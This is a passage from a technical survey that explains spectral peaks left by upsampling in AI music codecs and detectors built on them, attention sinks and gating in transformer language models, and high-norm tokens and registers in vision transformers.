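The derivation does not cover nonlinear functions, skip connections (which add an earlier signal to a later one) or batch normalization (which rescales internal signals). In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer recommended rejection, partly because a diagram of the matrices is an illustration and not a proof. Another asked whether copying the spectrum and uneven overlap are the same phenomenon. They are closely related, since both lead to the same flatness condition.

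A plain convolutional decoder with Encodec's strides is shift-equivariant, so shifting the latent by one step shifts the output by 320 samples, apart from edge effects. Shifting a constant latent changes nothing, so its output must repeat every 320 samples and can contain only multiples of 150 Hz. ReLU does not change this, because it applies the same function at every position. Skip connections between signals of the same length and normalization with fixed statistics do not change it either. The weights can remove any of the 161 components but cannot add one between them.

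Real music does not have a constant latent, so only experiments can show whether the peaks stand out. Afchar and colleagues passed music through Encodec and averaged the spectra after each layer of the decoder. Peaks appeared at the calculated frequencies, and later layers preserved them. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) passed a single click through the whole codec. A click has a flat spectrum, but the output's spectrum had regular ripples.

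### One codec trained four times

To test whether the peaks depend on training, Afchar and colleagues trained DAC four times with the same configuration. Two runs used the same music collection, FMA, but different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the course of training. The other two used MTAT and MTG-Jamendo, respectively. The peaks were at the same frequencies in all four versions, though their heights varied slightly. The MTAT version could be compared only up to 8,000 Hz, because MTAT's recordings contain nothing higher.

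Afchar and colleagues conclude that the artifacts depend solely on the architecture. The experiment supports this conclusion well for the positions of the peaks, which also have a mathematical explanation. The conclusion is too strong for the heights, which did differ among the four versions. The heights may also be similar partly because all four versions learned to reproduce music with the same kind of training objective. An objective that penalized the peaks might produce very different heights.

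### A linear detector

Afchar and colleagues then built a simple detector. It averages a track's spectrum over time, which smooths out the melody, and subtracts the local minima, leaving narrow peaks. A logistic regression then weights each frequency and adds up the results. In the first test, the generated tracks were real recordings passed through a codec or similar model. The detector correctly classified 99.68% of DAC's reconstructions, 99.81% of Encodec's and 99.97% of those from a third model, Musika!, and 99.87% of the originals. Each reconstruction had the same musical content as its original, so differences in style cannot explain these scores.

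The second test used songs from Suno and Udio, two commercial services that generate music from text prompts. The table compares results from the detector, which has about 10,000 weights, with published results for SpecTTTra, a transformer with about 20 million.

| Tracks | Version in training data | Linear detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | yes | 100% | 100% |
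| Suno v3 | no | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | no | 99.90% | 78% |
| Udio 130 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | no | 39.83% | 96% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because Afchar and colleagues had to replace the original real tracks, which were unavailable. The real and generated songs also came from different collections, so the detector may have learned some differences between them.

They suspect that the detector fails on Udio 32 because the architecture changed between the two versions. This fits the theory, since different strides can move the peaks to frequencies where the detector has no useful weights, but they could not check it because Udio's design is secret. SpecTTTra scores 96% on Udio 32, so the model must leave other traces.

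High accuracy alone does not prove that the detector relies on the predicted peaks. Its learned weights showed clear peaks for DAC, Encodec and Suno. The pattern was fuzzier for the other models, but the detector still detected their output well.

### Moving the peaks

Playing a track faster multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor. Raising the pitch by one semitone, the smallest step on a piano, moves a peak from 6,000 Hz to about 6,357 Hz. Afchar and colleagues expected such changes to defeat their detector, and Liu and colleagues confirmed this on music from ten generators. The detector missed 2.8% of the unaltered generated tracks but 93.6% after a pitch shift of one or two semitones and a 10% change in speed. It missed only 6.4% after equalization, which makes some frequency ranges louder or quieter but does not move the peaks. The detector evidently depends much more on where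 the peaks are than on their exact heights.

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the whole pattern moves together. Multiplying every frequency by c shifts the pattern by log c on a logarithmic frequency scale, so the detector slides one learned pattern along this scale and uses the best match. The table gives results for Suno v5. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tracks that are generated with the share of generated tracks that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1.

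| Training tracks | Test tracks | Original detector (F1) | Sliding pattern (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

The position of the best match also shows how much the speed was changed, with an average error of 0.0004 in the speed factor. This is strong evidence that a speed change shifts the pattern without destroying it.

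Pitch shifting is harder to handle. It usually stretches the track in time and then resamples it to the original length. According to Dugelay and colleagues, the stretching changes the strength of the peaks and the resampling moves them. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks, the new detector's F1 was only 0.279. But a generated track still scored higher than a real one 96.3% of the time, so a different threshold would probably help.

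Resampling without a change of speed leaves the peaks at the same frequencies but removes all frequencies above half the new sampling rate. *The AI music arms race* (2025) reports that resampling to 22,050 samples per second easily defeated a commercial detector. Detection based on the peaks may still work at that rate, because the linear detector's results on Suno and Udio came from tracks with only 16,000 samples per second.

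### Generators missing from the training data

Liu and colleagues also trained the linear detector ten times, leaving out one generator each time. The table shows the percentage of each generator's tracks that the detector missed.

| Generator | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mustango | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| JASCO | 0.9% | 7.9% |
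| AudioLDM2 | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

MusicGen and MAGNeT both use Encodec, so when one was left out of the training data, the detector could still learn the decoder's peaks from the other. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that these two models and JASCO were trained on the same licensed music. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, but the DAC experiment makes the decoder a likely cause. The result for Suno is harder to explain, because no version of Suno remained in the training data.

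Riffusion generates spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. A reviewer asked whether the theory applies to such models. Their transposed convolutions enlarge an image rather than a waveform, so the sound should not have the same peaks. However, after training on some Riffusion tracks, the detector identified most of the others, so the tracks must share some recurring trace.

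### Faint peaks

Even if the peaks are where the theory predicts, they may be too weak to find without knowing where to look. In *Generalising AI-Music Detection*, Bordovský (2026) tried to detect them without training. The first method measured how evenly spaced the peaks in a track's average spectrum were. The overtones of musical notes are also evenly spaced, so a generated track scored higher than a real one only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

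The second method measured narrow lines between 10,000 and 18,000 Hz that persisted throughout a track, since the decoder's peaks stay fixed as the notes change. This raised the figure to 68%. The average score was 1.56 for real music, 4.20 for AudioLDM and 3.36 for MusicGen, but only 1.61 for Suno and 0.80 for Udio.

Bordovský concludes that the best commercial systems suppress the artifact. The evidence is weak because the study used only eight to ten tracks per generator and ignored everything below 10,000 Hz. The linear detector had identified Suno and Udio songs using only frequencies from 1,000 to 8,000 Hz. A detector that has learned the peaks' positions can also combine many faint peaks better than a general measure of persistent lines can.

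Detectability also depends on the music. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) passed individual instruments through Encodec and mixed them with untouched recordings. A convolutional detector recognized reconstructed drums and guitar much more easily than vocals or bass, although the same decoder, with the same weights, reconstructed them all. When the reconstructed parts made up less than half of a mix's energy, the detector's median score stayed near 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results do not measure the peaks directly, because the detector could use other traces and the spectra compared in the paper were too smooth to show narrow peaks.

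Some of those traces may come from a different part of the codec. *ArtifactNet* (Oh, 2026) proposes quantization as the main source. Quantization replaces each latent value with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which loses information. A detector based on this idea reached an F1 of 0.983 on a test drawn from a collection covering 22 generators. Oh does not claim that quantization is the only cause, and the test does not separate its effects from those of upsampling. The peaks can occur without quantization, since Pons and colleagues found tones in untrained networks that do not quantize.

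### Whether listeners can hear them

Strong peaks are audible, and *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) cites descriptions of a "high-frequency buzzing noise". But Pons and colleagues note that other sounds can mask mild tones, which are hardly noticeable under broadband noise. In an industry survey cited by Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 97% of listeners could not reliably tell fully generated tracks from human recordings, so if finished songs contain peaks, most people probably don't notice them.

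Better upsampling can weaken the peaks further. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared upsampling layers on simple test tones in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*. Relative to the tones' own harmonics, the unwanted frequencies averaged −21.67 decibels for a transposed convolution with random weights and −53.93 for a layer with an accurate low-pass filter. Listeners rated singing from a network with the new layer at 68 out of 100, compared with 51 for an established network of the same size. The new network also had different activation functions, so the improvement may not come from the upsampling alone.

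## Softmax attention: weights that must sum to one

In attention, how much an input contributes to an output depends on the content of both, whereas in a convolution it depends only on their relative position. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to pass information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Each token has an internal vector x. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

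q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x.

It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j to get a score,

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₘ exp(s_im),

and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values,

y_i = Σⱼ a_ij v_j.

A layer runs many heads in parallel, combines their outputs and adds the result to the token's vector. Most language models use a causal mask, which limits both sums to token i and the tokens before it.

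### A weighted average over a set

Without the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on the order of the tokens. Rearranging them only changes the order of the terms in each sum, so a head gives "bites" the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Attention thus treats its input as a set, which suits a collection of objects but not a sentence. Transformers therefore usually use position encodings, which add information about position to the vectors or the scores. A causal mask also provides some information about position, because the first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on.

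The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. If the values are the numbers 2, 3 and 5, the output lies between 2 and 5 for every query, and no choice of W_Q and W_K can make it 0. This hard bias suits a head that looks something up, as long as at least one token is worth looking up.

Giving every key a low score does not reduce the total weight. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Ten keys that all score −100 get 10% each, just as they would if they all scored 100.

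### When no token is relevant

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head has nothing to add, but its weights must still sum to one. Spreading them evenly would add an average of unrelated values to the token's vector. Making all the values small would prevent this, but it would also make the head's output small after an apostrophe.

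A better solution is for one token to have a high score and a value near zero. Suppose one of ten keys scores 5 and the other nine score 0. That key gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the weight. If its value is zero and the other values have length 1, the output has length at most 0.06, compared with up to 0.9 for equal weights.

When there is no apostrophe, the apostrophe head attends to a special marker at the beginning of the text. Of all the tokens shown, this marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

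An attention sink is a token that receives much attention although it carries little that the query needs. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in widely used language models. The first token is an especially convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Sinks can also form at punctuation marks, at the separator tokens of older language models and at background patches in image models.

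The sink's score has to rise with the length of the text, because the weight is divided among more tokens. The table assumes that all other keys score 0.

| Number of keys | Weight of a key that scores 5 | Score needed for 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 16.6 |

A short key can produce a high score. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's keys still score highly because they point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

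A head that attends heavily to a sink isn't necessarily idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with negligible values from sinks that broadcast the same update to many tokens. Both produce the same vertical stripe in a plot of the attention weights, so telling them apart requires examining the values.

### Massive activations

In language models, sinks are often also high-norm tokens, because a few entries of their vectors, known as massive activations, are extremely large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these activations arise in Llama and Qwen models.

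The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and attention applies the same linear function to it in every text. This moves its vector toward a particular direction. An early feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, then produces huge values in a few entries of its output, and these values grow with the square of the vector's component in that direction. Later layers add to the vector without replacing it, so the huge values persist until layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

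Between those layers, the network normalizes each vector before using it:

RMSNorm(h) = √d h/‖h‖,

where d is now the number of entries in h. Take the vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 2, 1). After normalization both are approximately (2, 0, 0, 0), so their differences have almost vanished. A sink therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it.

The first token develops massive activations almost regardless of which token it is. In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens in the vocabulary did so when they came first, but they rarely did in other positions.

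Sun and colleagues also trained models with seven billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio is the percentage of heads in which a sink's average attention exceeds a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Normalization | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
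| Also after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, but sinks also form without them. Head dimension matters more. With 8 entries per key instead of 128, the sink ratio fell to 4.1%, probably because the keys were too small to keep the sink's key separate from the others. That model also predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 11.3.

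### A task that forces a sink

The apostrophe head shows only that a sink can be useful. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink is necessary for one type of task. In this task, each sequence begins with a fixed marker. The other tokens have random content, and one of them is labeled as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

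The main theorem concerns a single softmax attention head with nothing before or after it. For any ε and δ greater than zero, there is an error η such that every head with a worst-case error of at most η puts, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least 1 − ε of its weight on the marker at all positions except the trigger. The theorem assumes at least four tokens, vectors with at least five entries, and content drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density.

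The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the head keeps putting substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero. Those tokens must then have values near zero. They can't cancel one another instead, because the head must also output zero for shorter sequences that contain only one or two of them. But at the trigger, the head must output a mean that depends on the content of the same tokens. With values near zero, two sequences that differ only in one such token would get nearly the same output, although their correct means differ. The head can still vary how much of the trigger's own value it adds, but this changes the output along only one direction. The marker's value can be near zero without this conflict, because the head never has to output the marker's content.

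ReLU attention does not need a sink. It replaces the softmax weights with

a_ij = max(0, s_ij)/(i − 1),

for every position i after the first. These weights can all be zero, and Ran-Milo constructs a head that solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker. The division by i − 1 is there because ReLU attention naturally computes sums, while the task requires a mean.

Trained models showed the same contrast. On sequences of 16 tokens, softmax heads put nearly all their weight on the marker at every position except the trigger, while ReLU heads put almost none on it and were about as accurate. Since the task and training were the same, the normalization must have caused the difference.

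With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head had no sink. The theorem also covers only models that solve the task almost perfectly. Some unwanted output from a head may be acceptable in a language model, so the theorem doesn't prove that every observed sink is unavoidable.

Softmax alone does not produce a sink either. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained a small softmax transformer to find a value hidden in random symbols. When the training objective scored predictions at every position as well as the final answer, the model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token. When the objective scored only the final answer, the model put 4.9% there, with about the same accuracy. Rizwan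 and colleagues conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not, which goes too far because Ran-Milo removed sinks by changing only the architecture. A sink seems to need both softmax and a training objective that penalizes unwanted output, unlike the checkerboard, which even untrained generators produce.

### Sink logits

If sinks form because a head cannot output nothing, giving it another way to do so should make them unnecessary. The simplest is a sink logit, an extra term in the denominator:

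a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(s_im)).

Each head learns its own b. The extra term acts like a key whose value is always zero, so the weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to 1. With b = 5 and ten real keys that all score 0, those keys share 6% of the weight. If one of them scores 10 instead, it gets 99%.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, compared language models with and without a sink logit.

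| Model | Attention on the first token | Length of its value, relative to later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, standard | 6.0% | 0.42 |
| With a sink logit | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 350 million parameters, standard | 11% | 0.36 |
| With a sink logit | 0.7% | 1.01 |

With the sink logit, the first token no longer collects unused attention weight. That weight still has to go somewhere, and in the larger model the extra term took 53% of all attention.

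OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink logit in every head, shows much the same pattern. The sink logits take 48% of the attention in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in layers that attend to the whole text. Six of the whole-text layers still put 9% to 17% of their attention on the first token, but its value vector in those layers is at least as long as usual, so judging by the values, these heads are not idle.

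A learned extra token at the start of the text worked less well than the sink logit. In models with 10 million parameters, the sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0185, while the improvement from the extra token was too small to distinguish from chance. The token's value is learned and may not be zero, so it can still add something unwanted to the output.

### Gates

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, use

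y′ = y ⊙ σ(W x),

where x is the current token's vector, W is a learned matrix, σ squeezes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

In language models with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. It also lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, while the best of three ways of simply adding parameters reached only 5.953. Gating also made training more stable at high learning rates.

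Whether the sink disappears depends on what controls the gate. The table combines results from Qiu and colleagues, including some that Rizwan and colleagues reproduce, with those of Sun and colleagues. The columns measure different things, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Gate on the output | Attention on the first token (Qiu and colleagues) | Sink ratio (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
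| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Depends on the current token, separate for each head | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Depends on the current token, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 42.2% |

This fits the explanation that sinks let a head output nothing. Different heads are idle at different tokens, so a shared or fixed gate can't replace the sink.

A gate on the values is also limited because it acts on each token's value before the head averages them, without using the query. Such a gate can remove some effects of the attention sink while leaving the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues found that one reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Wang's experiments show how this can happen. With one value gate, the first token received 7.1% of attention, slightly more than in the standard model, but its value vector was no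 longer unusually short because the gate blocked the value instead.

The same gate lowered the loss by 0.0091 at 124 million parameters, compared with 0.0052 for the sink logit. The difference is within the uncertainty of the experiment, but a model doesn't have to lose its sink to benefit from gating. Wang attributes part of the benefit to filtering, because a value gate can suppress irrelevant content in individual tokens. By this account, filtering contributed almost none of the combined benefit in the smallest models, but nearly half at 350 million parameters.

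Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared the outputs of a trained model's attention layers just before and just after an output gate. Before the gate, the strongest pattern across token positions often matched the attention to the most-attended tokens. After it, the match was much weaker. Kim and colleagues count as a sink any token with at least half the attention of the most-attended one, so every text has at least one sink by definition, however little attention that sink gets. Their results therefore do not show that the gate merely hides sinks, and they are compatible with the low attention figures of Qiu and colleagues. The gate can prevent most of the sink from forming during training and then weaken what remains.

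The gate also has to learn to close, because an open gate gives a head no alternative to a sink. When Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to their small model, attention on the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. Three runs of the ungated model had ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so this difference means little. The gate was still mostly open after a short training run, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the models of Qiu and colleagues.

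### Contexts of a million tokens

It is not yet clear whether these remedies work in very long texts. According to Rizwan and colleagues, published measurements of sinks in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3, a language model that accepts a million tokens, combines gating with layers that do not use softmax. Its technical report includes benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan for testing it, but their experiments reached only 768 tokens.

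Those experiments do show that a sink can appear to weaken or strengthen as the text gets longer, depending on how it is measured. As the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the small ungated model's attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. But an equal share also shrinks with length, so the first token's attention rose from about 30 times an equal share to 97 times.

An average over all layers would be misleading for Kimi K3, because only 24 of its 93 layers can have a sink in the sense used here. The other 69 use linear attention, which stores the text in a fixed-size state and has no softmax weights.

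### The case for sinks as a useful mechanism

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. Repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1 and each takes the average, both end up with ½. A deep transformer averages many times, and a long text gives it more tokens to average. A sink reduces this mixing because its value is near zero, so attention weight placed on it adds almost nothing to the token's vector.

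They make this precise with an upper bound on how strongly a small change in one token can affect another after L layers. The change can travel from token to token along many paths. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path, with an allowance for each token's own vector, and adds up the products. If a sink takes 90% of the weight in two successive layers, a path that moves between ordinary tokens in both layers transmits at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

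Removing the beginning-of-text marker from Gemma 7B's input made the attention weights more even. It also made a change to one word, for example from "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model's internal vectors.

If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction about model size. The next table shows the percentage of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

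| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 46.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 80 | 73.5% |
| 405 billion parameters | 126 | 78.3% |

To test the second prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters, varying the length of the training texts but keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were nearly absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and much more common in those trained on longer texts.

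Other evidence links sinks to good performance. Sun and colleagues found fewer sinks in models trained with poorly chosen settings, and more after longer training. Doubling the training text raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the marker always first and then removed the marker, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

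That last result shows only that this model depends on its sink. Every training text included the marker, so removing it might have caused trouble even if sinks were dispensable. Replacing the zero padding in Stable Diffusion after training raises the same difficulty. A model trained without a sink might do just as well.

### Evidence that separates the two views

In both views, a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing. The views differ on why this is useful and whether the sink itself matters.

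Ran-Milo's one-layer models form sinks to produce an output of zero, even though they have no later layers in which repeated averaging could make tokens too similar. Limiting repeated mixing therefore can't be the only reason for sinks, though it may be an additional one in deep models.

The effect of text length is disputed. Sun and colleagues varied which positions in a text counted toward the training loss.

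| Positions that count | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

If sinks mainly protected against mixing over long texts, they should have been most common in the last two rows. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by taking up weight that would otherwise go to distant ones. This function is still useful, but it matters most when training includes short contexts. Their models were about 60 times larger than those Barbero and colleagues used in their experiment, which may explain part of the disagreement.

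Gated models provide the best evidence on whether the sink itself matters. They have few sinks and predict text at least as well as standard models. Evidently, a head needs a way to contribute nothing, and softmax attention provides one through a sink. This function is therefore not an artifact, but the pattern in the attention weights is, because its form follows from the normalization and it makes an uninformative token look important.

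*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other tokens start to act as sinks in the middle layers, where the sink at the first token is weakest, and remain sinks for between 2 and 22 layers. This finding is consistent with both views. The secondary sinks may be compensating for the weaker first sink, which would mean that the need for a sink persists through the network.

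A more direct test would be to repeat the word-change experiment on a gated model. If the change spreads no further than in a standard model with its sink, gates limit mixing as well as sinks do. If it spreads much further and the model still predicts text equally well, limiting mixing is less important than Barbero and colleagues suggest.

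## High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each patch into a token. A learned linear layer converts the patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds information about the patch's position. An image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P pixels produces HW/P² tokens, so a 224×224 image with 14×14 patches produces 256.

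Most vision transformers add a token called CLS (for "classification") to the patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information from the patches through attention. Its final vector summarizes the whole image, and a simple classifier can use it to name the main object. Some models average the final patch vectors instead.

In many trained models, the CLS token attends far more to a few patches of empty sky or blank wall than to the object in the picture. These patches are attention sinks, and many are also high-norm tokens.

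### Attention maps and feature maps

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) separately defines the two kinds of map in which the bright spots appear. An attention map shows how much attention the CLS token gives each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads. A feature map shows the norm, or length, of each patch's output vector before the final normalization. A bright spot is necessarily a high-norm token only in a feature map.

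Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) first described the spots in detail in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They wanted to explain why DINO's attention maps neatly outline objects while those of its successor, DINOv2, contain scattered bright spots. Both models learn from images without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, or about six patches in a grid of 256.

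These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbors. Darcet and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III, trained with labels, and OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions.

The original DINOv2 had a separate artifact in the positions of its high-norm tokens, which were much more common in some columns of the grid than in others. During training, the software shrank a 16×16 grid of position vectors to 7×7 without an anti-aliasing filter. The new grid points are about 2.3 old ones apart, so some of the old vectors contribute little to the result and receive small gradients. Passing equal gradients back through this resizing produced similar stripes, and adding the filter removed the stripes from the map of high-norm positions. The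 high-norm tokens remained, mostly near the borders, where photographs tend to show background.

### Position, pixels and class

To find out what the high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single patch token of the largest DINOv2 model.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
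| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm patch therefore contains less information about its own part of the image and more about the whole image. On aircraft, its score was close to the CLS token's 87.3%.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. They do not consider this harmful in itself, but it erases local content that tasks such as segmentation need.

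### Trained registers

Their remedy is to add extra tokens, called registers, for this computation. Each register starts as a learned vector with no image content, and the model discards it at the end. When they trained models with registers, the high norms appeared in the registers instead of the patches. Su and colleagues therefore describe registers as moving the attention sink rather than eliminating it.

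The registers also held the class information otherwise found in high-norm patches. In a model with one register, the register predicted the type of aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the high-norm patches of a model without registers. Adding four registers hardly changed how often an ordinary patch's position could be predicted from it (66.3% without registers, 65.8% with them), so any gain in local information is confined to the few patches that would otherwise have had high norms.

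Even so, those few patches can ruin methods that compare patches with one another. LOST, for example, finds objects without labels by measuring how similar patches are. The table shows how often it drew a correct box on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs.

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |

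OpenCLIP did not benefit, probably because LOST used its value vectors, which already lacked the high-norm spots. The spots were clearly visible in OpenCLIP's keys and queries. This resembles attention sinks in language models, which attract attention through their keys but add little through their values.

One register was enough to remove the visible spots. Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the vision transformer, also includes four by default.

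### The 2026 reassessment

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these tests on released versions of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (also called DeiT-III). They confirmed most of the findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but did not confirm that high-norm tokens require a large model. DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, both with fewer than 300 million parameters, also had high-norm tokens, and the norms in OpenCLIP-B were higher than in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINO and the two smallest DINOv2 models had none.

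Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so the claim that these tokens appear only above a certain model size was well supported only for DINOv2. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) suggests long training as a plausible cause in the small DeiT-III model.

The next table gives results from the reassessment, where the top 2% of patches by norm in each model count as high-norm. Even DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, therefore has patches that meet this threshold, and they serve as a useful control.

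| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: high-norm | Class: ordinary | Class: high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48% | 7.60% | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76% | 8.19% | 59.22% | 69.48% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53% | 7.05% | 69.18% | 78.96% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05% | 19.18% | 55.61% | 57.00% |

High-norm tokens carry clearly more class information than ordinary patches in every model except the control. The loss of position information is less general, because even ordinary patches in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M contain little information about their position. But in all four models, high-norm patches reconstructed their own pixels less accurately than ordinary patches did.

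The pattern does not hold in transformers that reduce the resolution in stages. In one of these, PVT-b2, high-norm tokens predicted their position with 100% accuracy but predicted the class less accurately than ordinary tokens did (63.54% against 69.29%). Perfect accuracy on position would be easy if high norms always occurred at the same few places in the grid, but such tokens would be quite unlike reused background patches.

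Baxevanakis and colleagues also found attention artifacts without high norms. In DINOv2-L, some patches dominated the attention map while the feature map looked much cleaner. They therefore call these patches high-attention tokens and criticize the earlier paper for treating the two kinds of artifact as one.

The separation may depend partly on which layer's output one measures. The last layer's attention operates on the second-to-last layer's output, whereas the feature map shows the last layer's output. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in SigLIP2-B, another image encoder, where outliers are strongest in the second-to-last layer. The dominant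 patches in DINOv2-L probably do have high norms when they enter the last layer.

In other models, the attention map and the feature map agree. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that attention spikes consistently coincide with high norms in the vision encoder of a model that handles both images and text. The two maps still need separate names, because a clean feature map does not guarantee a clean attention map.

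### Moving the high norms without retraining

Jiang and colleagues looked for the components that create high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP-B, the high norms appeared right after the feed-forward part of layer 6, and the CLS token's strong attention to those patches followed. Fewer than ten neurons in that part of the layer were consistently very active on the affected patches. (A neuron here is one entry of the feed-forward part's internal vector.)

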